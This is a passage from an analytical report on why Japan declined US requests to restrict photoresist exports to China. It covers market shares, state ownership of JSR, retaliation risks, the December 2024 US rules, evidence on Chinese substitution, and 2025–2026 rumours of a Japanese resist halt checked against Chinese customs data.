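Limits on chemicals were one of Washington's many requests. It also wanted Japanese and Dutch engineers to stop repairing restricted machines in China, and it wanted limits on spare parts. It asked Germany to stop the optics maker Zeiss from shipping lithography machine components to China. It hoped to bring Germany and South Korea into the existing arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands before a G7 summit in June. The German government had considered restricting exports of chip chemicals to China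 in 2023, but Chancellor Olaf Scholz had not taken a position.

Tokyo's stated reason made more sense for tools than for photoresist. Japan's tool controls had been in force for only about seven months, but it had never restricted ArF resist sales to China, so there was no effect to assess. The Dutch government gave the same answer, although the Netherlands has no comparable resist industry to protect. Both governments seem to have been reluctant to add any new controls, so Tokyo's reply is weak evidence that Japan was shielding its chemical companies in particular.

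Japan also had reason to worry about acting alone. South Korea was the second-largest exporter of chipmaking materials and parts to China after Japan, according to a Korean research institute that Fortune cited in April 2024. If Japan alone had cut off resist, Korean suppliers could have competed for the business. Fortune reported that the United States was asking Seoul to restrict equipment and technology for advanced logic and memory chips, but did not say that the request covered materials. Korean officials were wary too, because Samsung and SK Hynix had factories in China that Beijing could penalise.

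### What the resist makers could lose

Four Japanese companies dominate the photoresist market: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. They held 72.5 percent of it worldwide in 2021, according to a ResearchInChina estimate quoted in The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks*. JSR is the largest, with 27 percent by a Nomura estimate that Chiang and Hsiao cite.

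The Star values China's photoresist market at 12.3 billion yuan, or $1.75 billion. That is more than half of CSET's older estimate for the whole world, so it may include resist for displays and circuit boards. If the four companies have the same market share in China as they do worldwide, they sell about $1.3 billion of resist there a year.

This makes it possible to extend Khan's 2021 estimate of the gross margin that suppliers would lose over two years, which covered only toolmakers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* show a gross margin of 36.5 percent in 2024. Applying that margin to all four companies gives:

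$1.75 billion × 0.725 × 0.365 × 2 ≈ $930 million

The table sets this beside Khan's figures for American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers together.

| Sales cut off | Gross margin lost over two years |
|---|---|
| Tools for all Chinese fabs | $11.2 billion |
| Tools for production at 28 nm and below | $6.3 billion |
| Tools for production at 16 nm and below | $920 million |
| Japanese photoresist for all Chinese buyers | about $930 million |

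The resist figure is rough because TOK also sells other products and the Japanese share of the Chinese market could be higher than 72.5 percent. Even if Japanese companies supplied 95 percent of that market, the loss would be only about $1.2 billion. Japanese toolmakers would lose $2.8 billion if they bore only a quarter of the loss from a complete tool ban.

The loss would still matter to the companies, especially those that depend heavily on resist. TOK's sales rose 24 percent in 2024 to ¥201 billion ($1.27 billion), and its operating profit rose 46 percent. Quartr's *Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (4186) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2025), a digest of company documents, lists growth in China among the reasons for higher sales in the first nine months. TOK also increased its spending on property, plant and equipment from ¥14.7 billion in 2023 to ¥24.6 billion in 2024, and a company adding capacity has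 more to lose if a growing market closes. Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are larger groups with many other businesses, so resist sales to China matter less to them.

### The comparison with Tokyo Electron

In 2023 the Japanese government controlled 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment but spared photoresist, even though Japan sold more equipment than resist to China. Protecting its largest sales therefore doesn't fully explain its choice. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) report in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* that further controls would mainly affect Tokyo Electron, Japan's biggest toolmaker.

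The tool controls cost toolmakers less than expected. Tokyo Electron and ASML reported large sales increases in China after the American rules of 2022, and Chinese companies stocked up on less advanced equipment in case of further restrictions. In October 2024 the leaders of the House select committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, told Japan's ambassador that claims of harm to toolmakers "do not appear to stand up to scrutiny". Bloomberg's *Japan Pressed by US Lawmakers to Strengthen Chip Curbs on China* reports that they pointed to the companies' rising share prices.

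A ban covering every Chinese fab would have left resist makers with no older fabs to supply. Chinese buyers couldn't have made up for the lost sales by ordering years' worth in advance, because resist spoils within months. Under a ban limited to advanced fabs, the companies could have kept most of their Chinese customers. Japan therefore had a good commercial reason to refuse a general ban, but a much weaker one to refuse a narrow control on plants such as SMIC South.

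A government might also protect a small industry because it leads the world market. Japan leads by a wide margin in photoresist, while in tools it competes with American and Dutch companies. A ban could cost Japanese suppliers more than two years of sales if Chinese competitors improved during that time and then kept the customers. Khan's method leaves out this permanent loss because it assumes that sales recover when fabs elsewhere expand.

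### The state's purchase of JSR

By the spring of 2024, the Japanese state had a direct financial interest in photoresist. In June 2023 Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a state-backed fund, offered to buy the photoresist maker JSR for up to ¥903.9 billion, then about $6.3 billion. Shareholders had tendered 84.36 percent of the shares when the offer closed in April 2024, according to Communications Today's *Japanese govt-backed fund completes $6.5B takeover of chip maker JSR Corp*, and JIC planned to acquire the rest.

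JSR had approached the fund in November 2022, a month after the American rules. The stated purpose was to let JSR make long-term investments without worrying about short-term profits, and to help reorganise Japan's chip materials industry. Chemical Week notes that METI oversees JIC, so the ministry that decides on export licences also supervises the owner of the world's largest resist maker.

State ownership of JSR could make export controls more or less likely. JIC's investment arm seeks a financial return as well as policy goals (JSR, 2024), and JSR plans to return to the stock market eventually. A lasting loss of Chinese sales would lower the price the state could get for the company. But a company with no outside shareholders can give up sales more easily when the government asks. According to Taipei Times (2023), the purchase could make it easier for Tokyo to control compounds that advanced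 chipmaking needs.

The purchase also gave China some power over the industry for a time, because the deal needed approval from China's competition regulator. The regulator received the filing on 14 September 2023. JIC had hoped to open its offer in late December but had to wait for the regulator. On 22 January 2024 China raised the threshold above which companies must notify it of mergers, so the deal no longer needed approval. JIC's application to withdraw the filing went through on 19 February, and the offer opened a month later.

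American officials brought up tighter controls in Tokyo that same February. The Japanese government may have wanted to avoid provoking Beijing while the filing was pending, but neither JSR's announcement nor the reports of the talks connects the two. The review also can't explain why Japan was still reluctant in the autumn, long after the purchase was complete. It may have had a more lasting effect as a warning that if JIC went on to merge JSR with other materials companies, as its plans for the industry suggested, some of those deals might again need Chinese approval.

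### What the reports say about lobbying

The best-documented corporate lobbying in Japan came from the carmaker Toyota. Leonard and colleagues reported in September 2024 that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared China would retaliate against new chip controls. The government took Toyota seriously because of its size and its role in chip policy, which included investing in the factory complex that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was building in Kumamoto. Officials also gave major weight to Tokyo Electron's concerns.

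The reports on the talks describe no such approach by a chemical company. South China Morning Post names JSR and Shin-Etsu as leading resist makers but doesn't say whether either objected to the American request, and Leonard and colleagues don't mention resist makers. The resist makers' opposition to controls is therefore inferred from their interests, whereas people familiar with the talks described Toyota's opposition.

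The inference is reasonable, since the companies earned money in China and sales there were growing, but it is hard to check. Washington made its request in private, so companies had no published proposal to comment on, unlike in 2023, when METI released its draft tool list. JSR had an especially direct route to the government once JIC owned it, and would have had little need to complain in public. A lack of public protest would therefore be weak evidence of what chemical companies told officials.

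Lobbying in the United States also favoured controls on tools. American toolmakers had lost sales in China that Japanese and Dutch competitors could still make. The American companies suggested warning allied governments that their companies might face American licence requirements if they kept serving customers that American firms had to refuse. In August 2024 two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, complained to the Commerce Department that unilateral controls were harming American companies. They were willing to support tariffs on chipmaking tools from allied countries whose companies competed with American ones.

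American materials suppliers had a similar grievance, because Entegris had lost business at SMIC South that foreign companies could take over. But toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA stood to lose far more. The lawmakers' August and October letters concerned equipment, and Japanese officials who read them would have concluded that Washington cared most about Tokyo Electron.

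### China's threat and Toyota's worry

In several meetings, senior Chinese officials warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, according to Leonard and colleagues. The idea that Beijing would cut off critical minerals came from Toyota, which needed them to make cars. The reports don't say that Chinese officials named this measure.

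Toyota's fear had some basis. China had suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 after a clash at sea, and in 2023 it had restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. American officials were concerned enough to work with Japan on a plan to secure other supplies of critical minerals. They expected to overcome Tokyo's worries and reach an agreement by the end of 2024.

The threat is better evidence about tools than about materials, because Tokyo had already responded coolly on photoresist by March and the reports of Chinese warnings date from September. Japanese officials may have feared retaliation earlier, given what happened in 2010, but they reportedly gave a different reason.

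Still, fear of retaliation should weigh more heavily against a resist ban than against further tool controls. A resist ban would do damage much sooner and, if it covered older fabs, would hurt far more of Chinese industry. The Chinese government would have a stronger reason to retaliate and would need to do so quickly. Restricting mineral exports would suit that purpose, because manufacturers use up minerals continuously, as fabs use up resist.

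By the same reasoning, Japan has a motive to hold back a ban on resist. While Japan still supplies resist, the threat to stop can discourage China from cutting off minerals. Once Japan imposes a ban, it can only offer to lift it, and that offer loses value as Chinese fabs find substitutes. The Star reported in January 2026 that an economist at the Japan Research Institute had described chipmaking equipment and chemicals as "important cards" for Japan in a dispute with China. There is no direct evidence that Japanese officials reasoned this way in 2024, but such reasoning would explain why they declined to restrict resist at Washington's request while continuing to strengthen the industry.

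A narrow control would have provoked China less than a broad ban. China had already put up with the American letters about SMIC South and years of restrictions on EUV machines. If METI had refused resist licences for one or two plants, China might have reacted no more strongly than it did to new limits on tools. The retaliation explanation, like the commercial one, is therefore most convincing as a reason for avoiding a broad ban.

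### The limits of American pressure

The strongest American threat was the foreign direct product rule, which could place Japanese goods under American licensing without Tokyo's consent. In talks with allies over the summer of 2024, Biden administration officials raised the possibility of using it. The officials preferred a diplomatic solution, and allied governments considered the rule draconian. By October the administration had decided to exempt key allies in its latest proposal, according to Bloomberg.

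To keep up the pressure, Representatives Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi warned that Washington could still use the rule, and mentioned Treasury Department powers as another option. They also suggested denying American chip subsidies to companies or countries that shipped advanced tools to China. Toolmakers had received no direct grants under the subsidy programme, but their customers could claim a 25 percent tax credit on equipment they bought for American fabs.

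The timing made delay more likely. Allies did not want to adopt new rules before the American presidential election in November, and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, was about to step down. An American official said Kishida's departure would not affect the talks because Tokyo had built agreement across its government.

These threats were much weaker for photoresist than for tools, so Washington depended almost entirely on persuasion to limit materials. The foreign direct product rule applies far more easily to machines full of chips than to chemicals, and subsidy rules aimed at companies that ship tools would not have affected resist makers. Tariffs on Japanese tools could in principle have been used to punish resist sales, but the lawmakers proposed them to protect American toolmakers.

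Washington also wanted Japan to end repairs of advanced machines in China and match the next round of American tool controls. Pressing hard for photoresist limits could have made those concessions harder to get. The reports don't say whether American officials dropped the request for limits on chemicals or gave it a low priority, but the talks described in accounts from September and October are about equipment.

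### The December 2024 rule

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced its new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also announced the addition of 140 organisations to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment companies.

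The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added no materials to the control list. It changed entries for chips, equipment, software and technology, but none in category 3C, where most materials are. The rule mentioned chemicals only to describe machines. For example, one new entry covers tools that build insulators for advanced DRAM by injecting two metal precursors as liquids, but the rule created no entry for the precursors themselves.

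The new foreign direct product rules also targeted equipment. One applies to the most sensitive tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of tools and parts when the transaction involves companies that BIS marks with "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Both can apply to a foreign machine just because it contains a chip. BIS reasoned that American tools are so common in fabs that almost any chip has passed through at least one of them. An exporter whose listed machine contains a chip must therefore assume the rule may apply until it can show otherwise. Photoresist contains no chip, so it would not meet this test even if BIS had listed it.

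BIS exempted 33 countries from the main requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. It said the exempt governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal authority to control the important tools themselves. Other countries could earn an exemption from the rule on the most sensitive tools by adopting equivalent controls, but Japan did not have to adopt them. By exempting Japan, the administration gave up its main means of forcing Tokyo to match the new American list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* shows that the list of exempt countries was still in force in March 2026.

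Despite the exemption, a Japanese-owned company could need a licence to supply some tools to a footnote 5 company if it shipped them from a plant in a country outside a wider group of American partners. Chinese-owned companies in Japan did not qualify for the exemption. No comparable restriction applied to Japanese resist, wherever its makers produced it.

The rule did affect American materials indirectly, because suppliers now needed a licence to send American chemicals, as well as tools, to the fabs added to the Entity List. But BIS created an exception for listed fabs that were not yet making advanced chips, though only one organisation qualified at first. Suppliers could send such a fab many goods without a licence, including American ArF resist, if they gave BIS 45 days' notice and the fab did not use the goods for advanced chips.

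BIS also adopted an approach to tools used for both old and advanced chips that could have worked for ArF resist. It moved seven types of tool, including some older immersion scanners, to a new entry, 3B993. BIS wrote that these tools had "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production" and did not justify a licence requirement for all of China. Exporters would need a licence under this entry only for footnote 5 companies. A year earlier, BIS had defended its tool list by saying that nearly everything on it was specific to advanced chips. By December 2024, BIS had a way to restrict a product used in both kinds of fab only at named plants, so the use of ArF resist in older fabs was no longer a sufficient reason to leave it uncontrolled.

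Applying that model to photoresist would have achieved little unless Japan's METI adopted a similar control on named plants. Such a control would have cost Japanese suppliers far less than a general ban.

China retaliated even though the list left out materials. It announced a ban in principle on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter reviews of graphite exports, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The ban did not cover Japanese buyers, so Toyota kept its supplies for the time being.

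## By 2025: whether sparing materials slowed Chinese substitution

At the end of 2024, after two more rounds of American tool controls, Japanese companies could still sell ArF resist to most Chinese fabs. One possible reason is fear of speeding up substitution. A ban would hurt the fabs at first, but they might then stop needing Japanese resist sooner. BIS and METI did not give this reason when they published their lists, and most people who make the argument apply it to tools. The tool controls provide some evidence of whether bans speed up substitution.

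### How a ban could help Chinese suppliers

A fab that can buy a proven foreign product has little reason to try a new Chinese one. Liu and Zhu (2019) explained in a Chinese trade newspaper that new materials took a long time to develop and that fabs then took a long time to test and adopt them. Without results from a working production line, a supplier can't easily find out what to improve.

In *China Semicap*, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Bernstein report that Chinese fabs treated Chinese toolmakers as "backups" until October 2022, because buying from the world leaders was the quickest way to learn advanced processes. Under the controls, a fab that did not help Chinese toolmakers risked having no machines for its next advanced line, so fabs let these toolmakers test even early prototypes in production and spent more on checking and improving the machines. As the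 tools became more reliable, smaller fabs began to buy them too.

Foreign suppliers may never win this business back. Lin and colleagues report that some new Chinese tools for older nodes perform about as well as foreign ones and cost about 20 percent less. A fab that has paid to qualify one of these tools has no reason to switch back if the ban ends.

Photoresist, which suppliers tailor to each fab, could follow the same course. South Korean fabs also turned to domestic hydrogen fluoride only after Japan restricted exports of it in 2019.

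Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study, that broad American tool controls have sped up China's replacement of American tools. American companies told them that Chinese officials were requiring fabs to buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of Chinese suppliers. Fabs were also switching from American machines to machines from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which would gain from looser controls, funded the study, but the Bernstein analysts, who write for investors, describe much the same mechanism.

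Reinsch and colleagues make an exception for technology, such as EUV lithography, that is highly specific to advanced uses and that China can neither buy elsewhere nor develop quickly. ArF resist meets only part of this test, because ordinary chips need it too. A joint ban by Japan, South Korea and the United States would leave China with few other foreign sources, but it would also give Chinese suppliers the whole Chinese market, which is the risk described in the substitution argument.

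### China's earlier push for self-sufficiency

The usual reply to the worry that controls on materials would encourage substitution is that China was going to replace foreign suppliers anyway. Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, called that worry "moot at this point". If that is right, leaving materials uncontrolled mainly gives China time, because its fabs keep making chips with imported resist while its own suppliers catch up.

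China's substitution policy is older than the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 study by Gregory Allen, traces it to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap then called for Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production by 2020 and 30 percent for 20 to 14 nm by 2025. It also set targets for China to make its own immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030.

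Resist was part of the same effort. The chemicals company Jiangsu Aisen dates major state support for chip resist to 2008 in the summary of its 2024 annual report, *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025). In March 2021, more than a year before the American rules of October 2022, Nata, another Chinese chemicals company, described its ArF resist project as central to a national programme. It expected the project to speed up the replacement of imports throughout the ArF resist supply chain.

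China had wanted to replace foreign suppliers for years without managing it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, argues that subsidies had limited effect until 2021 because Chinese customers preferred foreign products, and that the controls gave those customers a reason to buy Chinese ones.

The Chinese government can also require chipmakers to buy from domestic suppliers. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cites reports that chipmakers must buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers to get approval for expansion. The government has been pressing fabs to favour qualified Chinese resist suppliers, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025).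 But a fab can't comply if no Chinese resist works in its process, and few Chinese ArF resists do.

### Chinese shares of the tool market

Estimates vary widely on how much of its chipmaking equipment China makes itself. Besides the studies already named, Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives figures for 2021 and 2025. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports figures from the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

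| Source | What the share measures | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chinese suppliers' share of spending on wafer-fab equipment in China | 4% (2019), 8% (2021), 13% (2022), 14% (2023), 16% (2024), 21% (2025) |
| Allen | Chinese suppliers' share of equipment bought in China, by value | 9.6% (2023) |
| Yole Group | "Localization rate" for chipmaking equipment | 8% (2021), 23.2% (2025) |
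| Reinsch and colleagues | Share of tools produced domestically | 21% (2022), 40% (2023) |
| TrendForce, from the industry association | Chinese-made share of equipment used in China | 25% (2024), 35% (2025) |

The estimates for 2023 range from under 10 percent to 40 percent. Counting machines gives a higher share than measuring spending, because Chinese companies mostly sell cheaper tools. Reinsch and colleagues also cite the investment bank Huatai's finding that Chinese suppliers won 47 percent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders in the first eight months of 2023. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, checked Huatai's report and found that it counted machines, covered few companies and left out most of the advanced fabs. The Bernstein series is the most useful for tracking change, because it measures spending the same way every year.

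That series shows no sharp break at the October 2022 rules. The Chinese share rose by nine percentage points in the three years to 2022 and by eight points in the three years after. The effect may have come later, since Chinese toolmakers generally book revenue about a year after an order. The share rose by 3.5 points a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.5 from 2019 to 2023, which is consistent with a modest acceleration. Lin and colleagues expect a further rise to 26 percent in 2026.

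The share varies widely by type of tool. The next table compares Bernstein's figures for the Chinese market, from a second report by Lin and colleagues, with CSET's figures for Chinese companies' share of the world market.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of China's market, 2025 | Chinese share of the world market, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Etch | 31% (dry etch only) | Under 3% to almost 9% (includes cleaning) |
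| Deposition | 27% | 2% to 7% |
| Doping, such as ion implantation | 13% | – |
| Process control, such as inspection | 10% | – |
| Lithography | Low single digits | Almost no gain |

The industry association puts etch and deposition above 40 percent. For lithography, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* gives about 18 percent, several times Bernstein's estimate. That figure is hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that China's leading lithography company has 4 percent of the world market even for i-line machines.

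Lithography tools have faced some of the strictest controls, including the Dutch refusal since 2019 to allow exports of EUV machines to China, yet Chinese suppliers have gained the least market share in lithography. Market share can understate early progress, though, because prototypes have no sales. Shivakumar and colleagues mention reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers.

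### Chinese shares of the materials market

The estimates for resist agree more closely. The table adds figures from moomoo's *Hengkun New Materials IPO on the STAR has been accepted* and Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*. Hengkun is a Chinese maker of resists and related coatings.

| Source | What the share measures | i-line | KrF | ArF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
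| Jiangsu Aisen, from a materials trade association | Domestic share in China | 20–25% (with the older g-line) | About 3% | – |
| moomoo, from the research firm Frost & Sullivan | Domestic share for 300 mm wafers | About 10% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Tom's Hardware, from TrendForce | Domestic share in China | About 20% (with g-line) | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| TrendForce, from Commercial Times | Share of China's demand met at home | – | About 5% | Almost none |

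The figures probably differ partly because Frost & Sullivan's cover only fabs that use 300 mm wafers. TrendForce also reports that China made about 10 percent of all its resist in 2024 and was aiming for 40 percent in 2026. China could get much closer to that target by making more resist for coarse layers, so the target is weak evidence about ArF resist. None of these sources tracks ArF resist from year to year, so they can't show whether its share was growing.

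Wet chemicals follow the same pattern. Jiangsu Aisen reports that Chinese companies do well in general-purpose chemicals, especially inorganic ones, even for nodes from 28 to 14 nm. But China imports nearly all of the specially formulated mixtures that 300 mm fabs use below 28 nm. For wafers, Chinese industry commentary puts the domestic share at about 60 percent for the older 200 mm size and 10 to 15 percent for 300 mm, but gives no year or definition for these figures.

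Chinese suppliers have gained far more in etch and deposition, which faced controls, than in ArF resist, which mostly escaped them. Taken alone, this comparison supports the argument that controls speed up substitution. Lithography counts against it, because Chinese companies have so far sold few lithography tools even though controls there are strict. How hard a product is to make seems to matter at least as much as whether foreign governments restrict it.

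### What Allen found

Allen tested the substitution argument with Chinese policy documents and financial data from toolmakers in China, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very quickly since 2015, both before and after the 2022 rules, though growth had slowed somewhat since 2021. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China also kept growing. At the three largest American companies, sales growth in China outpaced growth elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024.

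Allen concluded that "China's greatest progress came in sectors with no export controls". The United States did not restrict equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts in China, and those suppliers now also serve Tesla's competitors. China can therefore replace foreign suppliers without a ban, but these cases don't show how fast it would have done so under one. Advanced resist is also a very different product from a solar panel.

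In a September 2024 assessment that Allen cites, Bernstein expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. Governments had controlled many kinds of equipment and few materials, yet both sectors were behind. This suggests that leaving most materials uncontrolled was not the main reason Chinese materials suppliers lagged, though the targets for the two sectors may not have been equally ambitious.

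The industry association later announced that equipment had reached 35 percent, beating a 30 percent target for 2025. However, that figure covers tools in general, while the roadmap target Allen quotes was for 20 to 14 nm equipment.

Allen also points out that controls can hinder Chinese suppliers, as American limits on parts and expertise have hindered toolmakers. Chinese resist makers face no equivalent limits. If Japan banned finished resist but kept selling the ingredients, Chinese resist makers would gain customers without losing supplies. A ban meant to have a lasting effect would therefore also have to cover the special resins and other ingredients.

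### Why these comparisons can't isolate the effect of controls

Part of the growth in Chinese tool sales came before the October 2022 controls. Fuller found that Chinese companies' share of deposition tools bought by Chinese foundries rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, nearly all of which preceded the controls. In the same ten months, Chinese suppliers made about 87 percent of the etching-tool sales to GTA, a state-controlled maker of older types of chips. The American rules were not aimed at such fabs, and Fuller sees GTA's purchases as a sign of government support for Chinese suppliers.

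Subsidies were also changing. The second phase of China's national chip fund directed significant sums to toolmakers, and in August 2020 the government promised them new tax breaks. Nexchip, a Chinese chipmaker, has described subsidies for fabs where Chinese tools make up more than half of the equipment at 120 nm and older nodes, or a quarter at 40 and 28 nm. The government may have chosen to support products it feared losing, in which case the controls caused some of the subsidies.

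Stockpiling distorts the shares in the other direction, because early purchases of foreign tools temporarily lowered the Chinese share. In mid-2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said Chinese customers would probably cut orders while they absorbed the machines they had already bought. ASML's sales in China did fall in 2025. Fabs can't stockpile resist for long, so a resist ban would send demand to Chinese suppliers much sooner.

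Companies also look for substitutes before a ban, when they expect one. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers. The project involved more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. Allen notes that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time.

Something similar has happened with photoresist. TrendForce reports that a fund backed by YMTC invested 40 million yuan in Hengkun's share sale, which was to help pay for about 500 tonnes of new KrF and ArF capacity. If fabs are preparing for a ban on materials they can still buy, substitution in uncontrolled materials is a poor guide to how much would have happened without any controls.

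### How strong the argument is for ArF resist

ArF resist fits the substitution argument well in one respect, because Chinese suppliers lack qualified products and customers more than anything else. Hengkun told the Shanghai stock exchange in 2025 that customers were still testing its ArF resist. More than 90 percent of its sales of self-made lithography materials came from other coatings. Tongcheng New Materials could make 1,000 tonnes of chip resist a year, but in 2026 it was still developing its ArF and KrF products and having customers certify them. Dinglong's first orders for ArF and KrF resist, from two Chinese chipmakers, were worth just over 1 million yuan, roughly one ten-thousandth of The Star's 12.3 billion yuan estimate for China's resist market.

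A ban would make fabs much more willing to test these products, but it would also do great damage in the meantime. Whether faster substitution is a good reason not to impose one depends on how much progress Chinese suppliers would make without it.

Suppose they would need *T* years to supply every advanced fab if imports continued, but only *B* years under a ban. If they progress steadily and Japan waits *t* years before imposing the ban, the shortage lasts about:

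*B* × (1 − *t*/*T*) years

If *B* is three years, a figure chosen only for illustration, an immediate ban would cause a three-year shortage. If Chinese suppliers would otherwise need eight years to catch up, waiting four years would cut the shortage to a year and a half. If they would otherwise need 30 years, the same delay would cut it only to 2.6 years. Japan therefore loses more leverage by waiting when Chinese suppliers are catching up faster.

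Until about 2024, Chinese photoresist makers had made almost no progress in ArF resist, with a share below 1 percent after some 16 years of state support. Even an interruption in supply may not have changed much. TrendForce relays a report that a temporary pause in supplies from Shin-Etsu in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20 percent, and China still depended almost entirely on Japan for ArF resist four years later. This record supports the case for sparing materials, because continued sales had not led to much Chinese competition.

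By 2026 the case that sparing materials had slowed Chinese substitution was weaker. Chinese companies were adding capacity, and fabs were testing their products and investing in suppliers. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) reports that Xuzhou B&C Chemical aims to mass-produce several core materials for advanced resists within five years. Companies often miss such targets, but the work had started even though Japan had not banned exports of ArF resist.

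The substitution argument also counts against a narrow ban on plants such as SMIC South, even though such a ban would otherwise seem to hurt Japan least. Other Chinese fabs would still have Japanese resist but would fear losing it next, as YMTC feared losing American tools in 2019. They would then have a strong reason to qualify Chinese suppliers while they could do so without stopping production. Allen makes this point about tool controls, warning that "half measures incur nearly all of the costs" of an aggressive policy and bring few of its benefits.

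## Late 2025 to 2026: materials in the dispute between China and Japan

By 2025 Chinese fabs were testing domestic photoresist, partly because they feared losing the Japanese supply. That November the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, gave them more reason to worry by suggesting that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) dates the strain between the two countries from this remark. According to The Financial Express, China demanded that Takaichi retract the remark, but she did not.

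### China's measures against Japan

China soon stopped importing Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 its Ministry of Commerce banned exports to Japan of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, if they were for military users or would add to Japan's military strength. Japan protested the same day. Three days later, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the trade minister said the ban's scope was still too unclear to judge its effect on industry. By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that China was also restricting rare earth exports to Japan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan calls for 'smooth' trade after reports China delaying imports* (2026).

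On 7 January, a day after the export ban, the Chinese ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into dichlorosilane, a gas that Japanese companies sell to Chinese fabs (DW, 2026).

On 24 February China named 40 Japanese organisations, and on 29 June it named 40 more. Half of each group went on a control list, which bars Chinese exporters from sending them any dual-use items. The other half went on a watch list, which means closer checks, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). Asia Times's examples from February are defence businesses, such as the shipbuilding arm of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

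On 7 September the ministry ruled provisionally that Japanese companies were dumping dichlorosilane. Since 8 September, importers have had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2 percent of the gas's value. The investigation is due to end in January 2027, but the ministry can extend it by six months (Wang, 2026, *China initiates anti-dumping probe into Japanese chemical import*).

### Reports that Japan had stopped selling photoresist

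Around 18 November 2025, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended photoresist shipments to China. None of the three sells finished photoresist. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for photoresist. Asia Times suspected stock speculators of spreading the story. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in the photoresist maker Nata rose 11.1 percent and shares in Guofeng New Materials rose 46.5 percent.

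Asia Times had called the claim that Japan had halted photoresist shipments to China unverified, but Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* (2025) cited Asia Times as reporting an apparent halt, and added that industry insiders considered it "a settled matter".

A more plausible version of the rumour named companies that do make resist. TrendForce relayed a report in the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused ArF resist shipments to certain Chinese fabs. But the newspaper's industry sources suggested that the rumours might have begun when Shin-Etsu, short of capacity for KrF resist, limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers.

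An article on the Chinese web portal NetEase repeated the story on 22 June 2026. According to the article, TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking new orders for ArF and EUV resist and had cut back on KrF. It also reported that Chinese resist imports from Japan had fallen about 95 percent in the first quarter, from 2,200 tonnes a year earlier to 111.3 tonnes. Neither the Japanese government nor the companies confirmed a coordinated halt.

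### Checking the figures against customs data

The Chinese article *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* ("Japan doesn't dare cut off photoresist"; Shi, 2026) compared the story with Chinese customs statistics. The table gives both sets of figures for imports from Japan in 2026, in tonnes.

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Semiconductor-grade" resist, according to the story | 69.2 | 0 | 42.1 | – | – |
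| All photoresist, according to Chinese customs | 1,622 | 1,495 | 1,958 | 1,910 | 1,939 |

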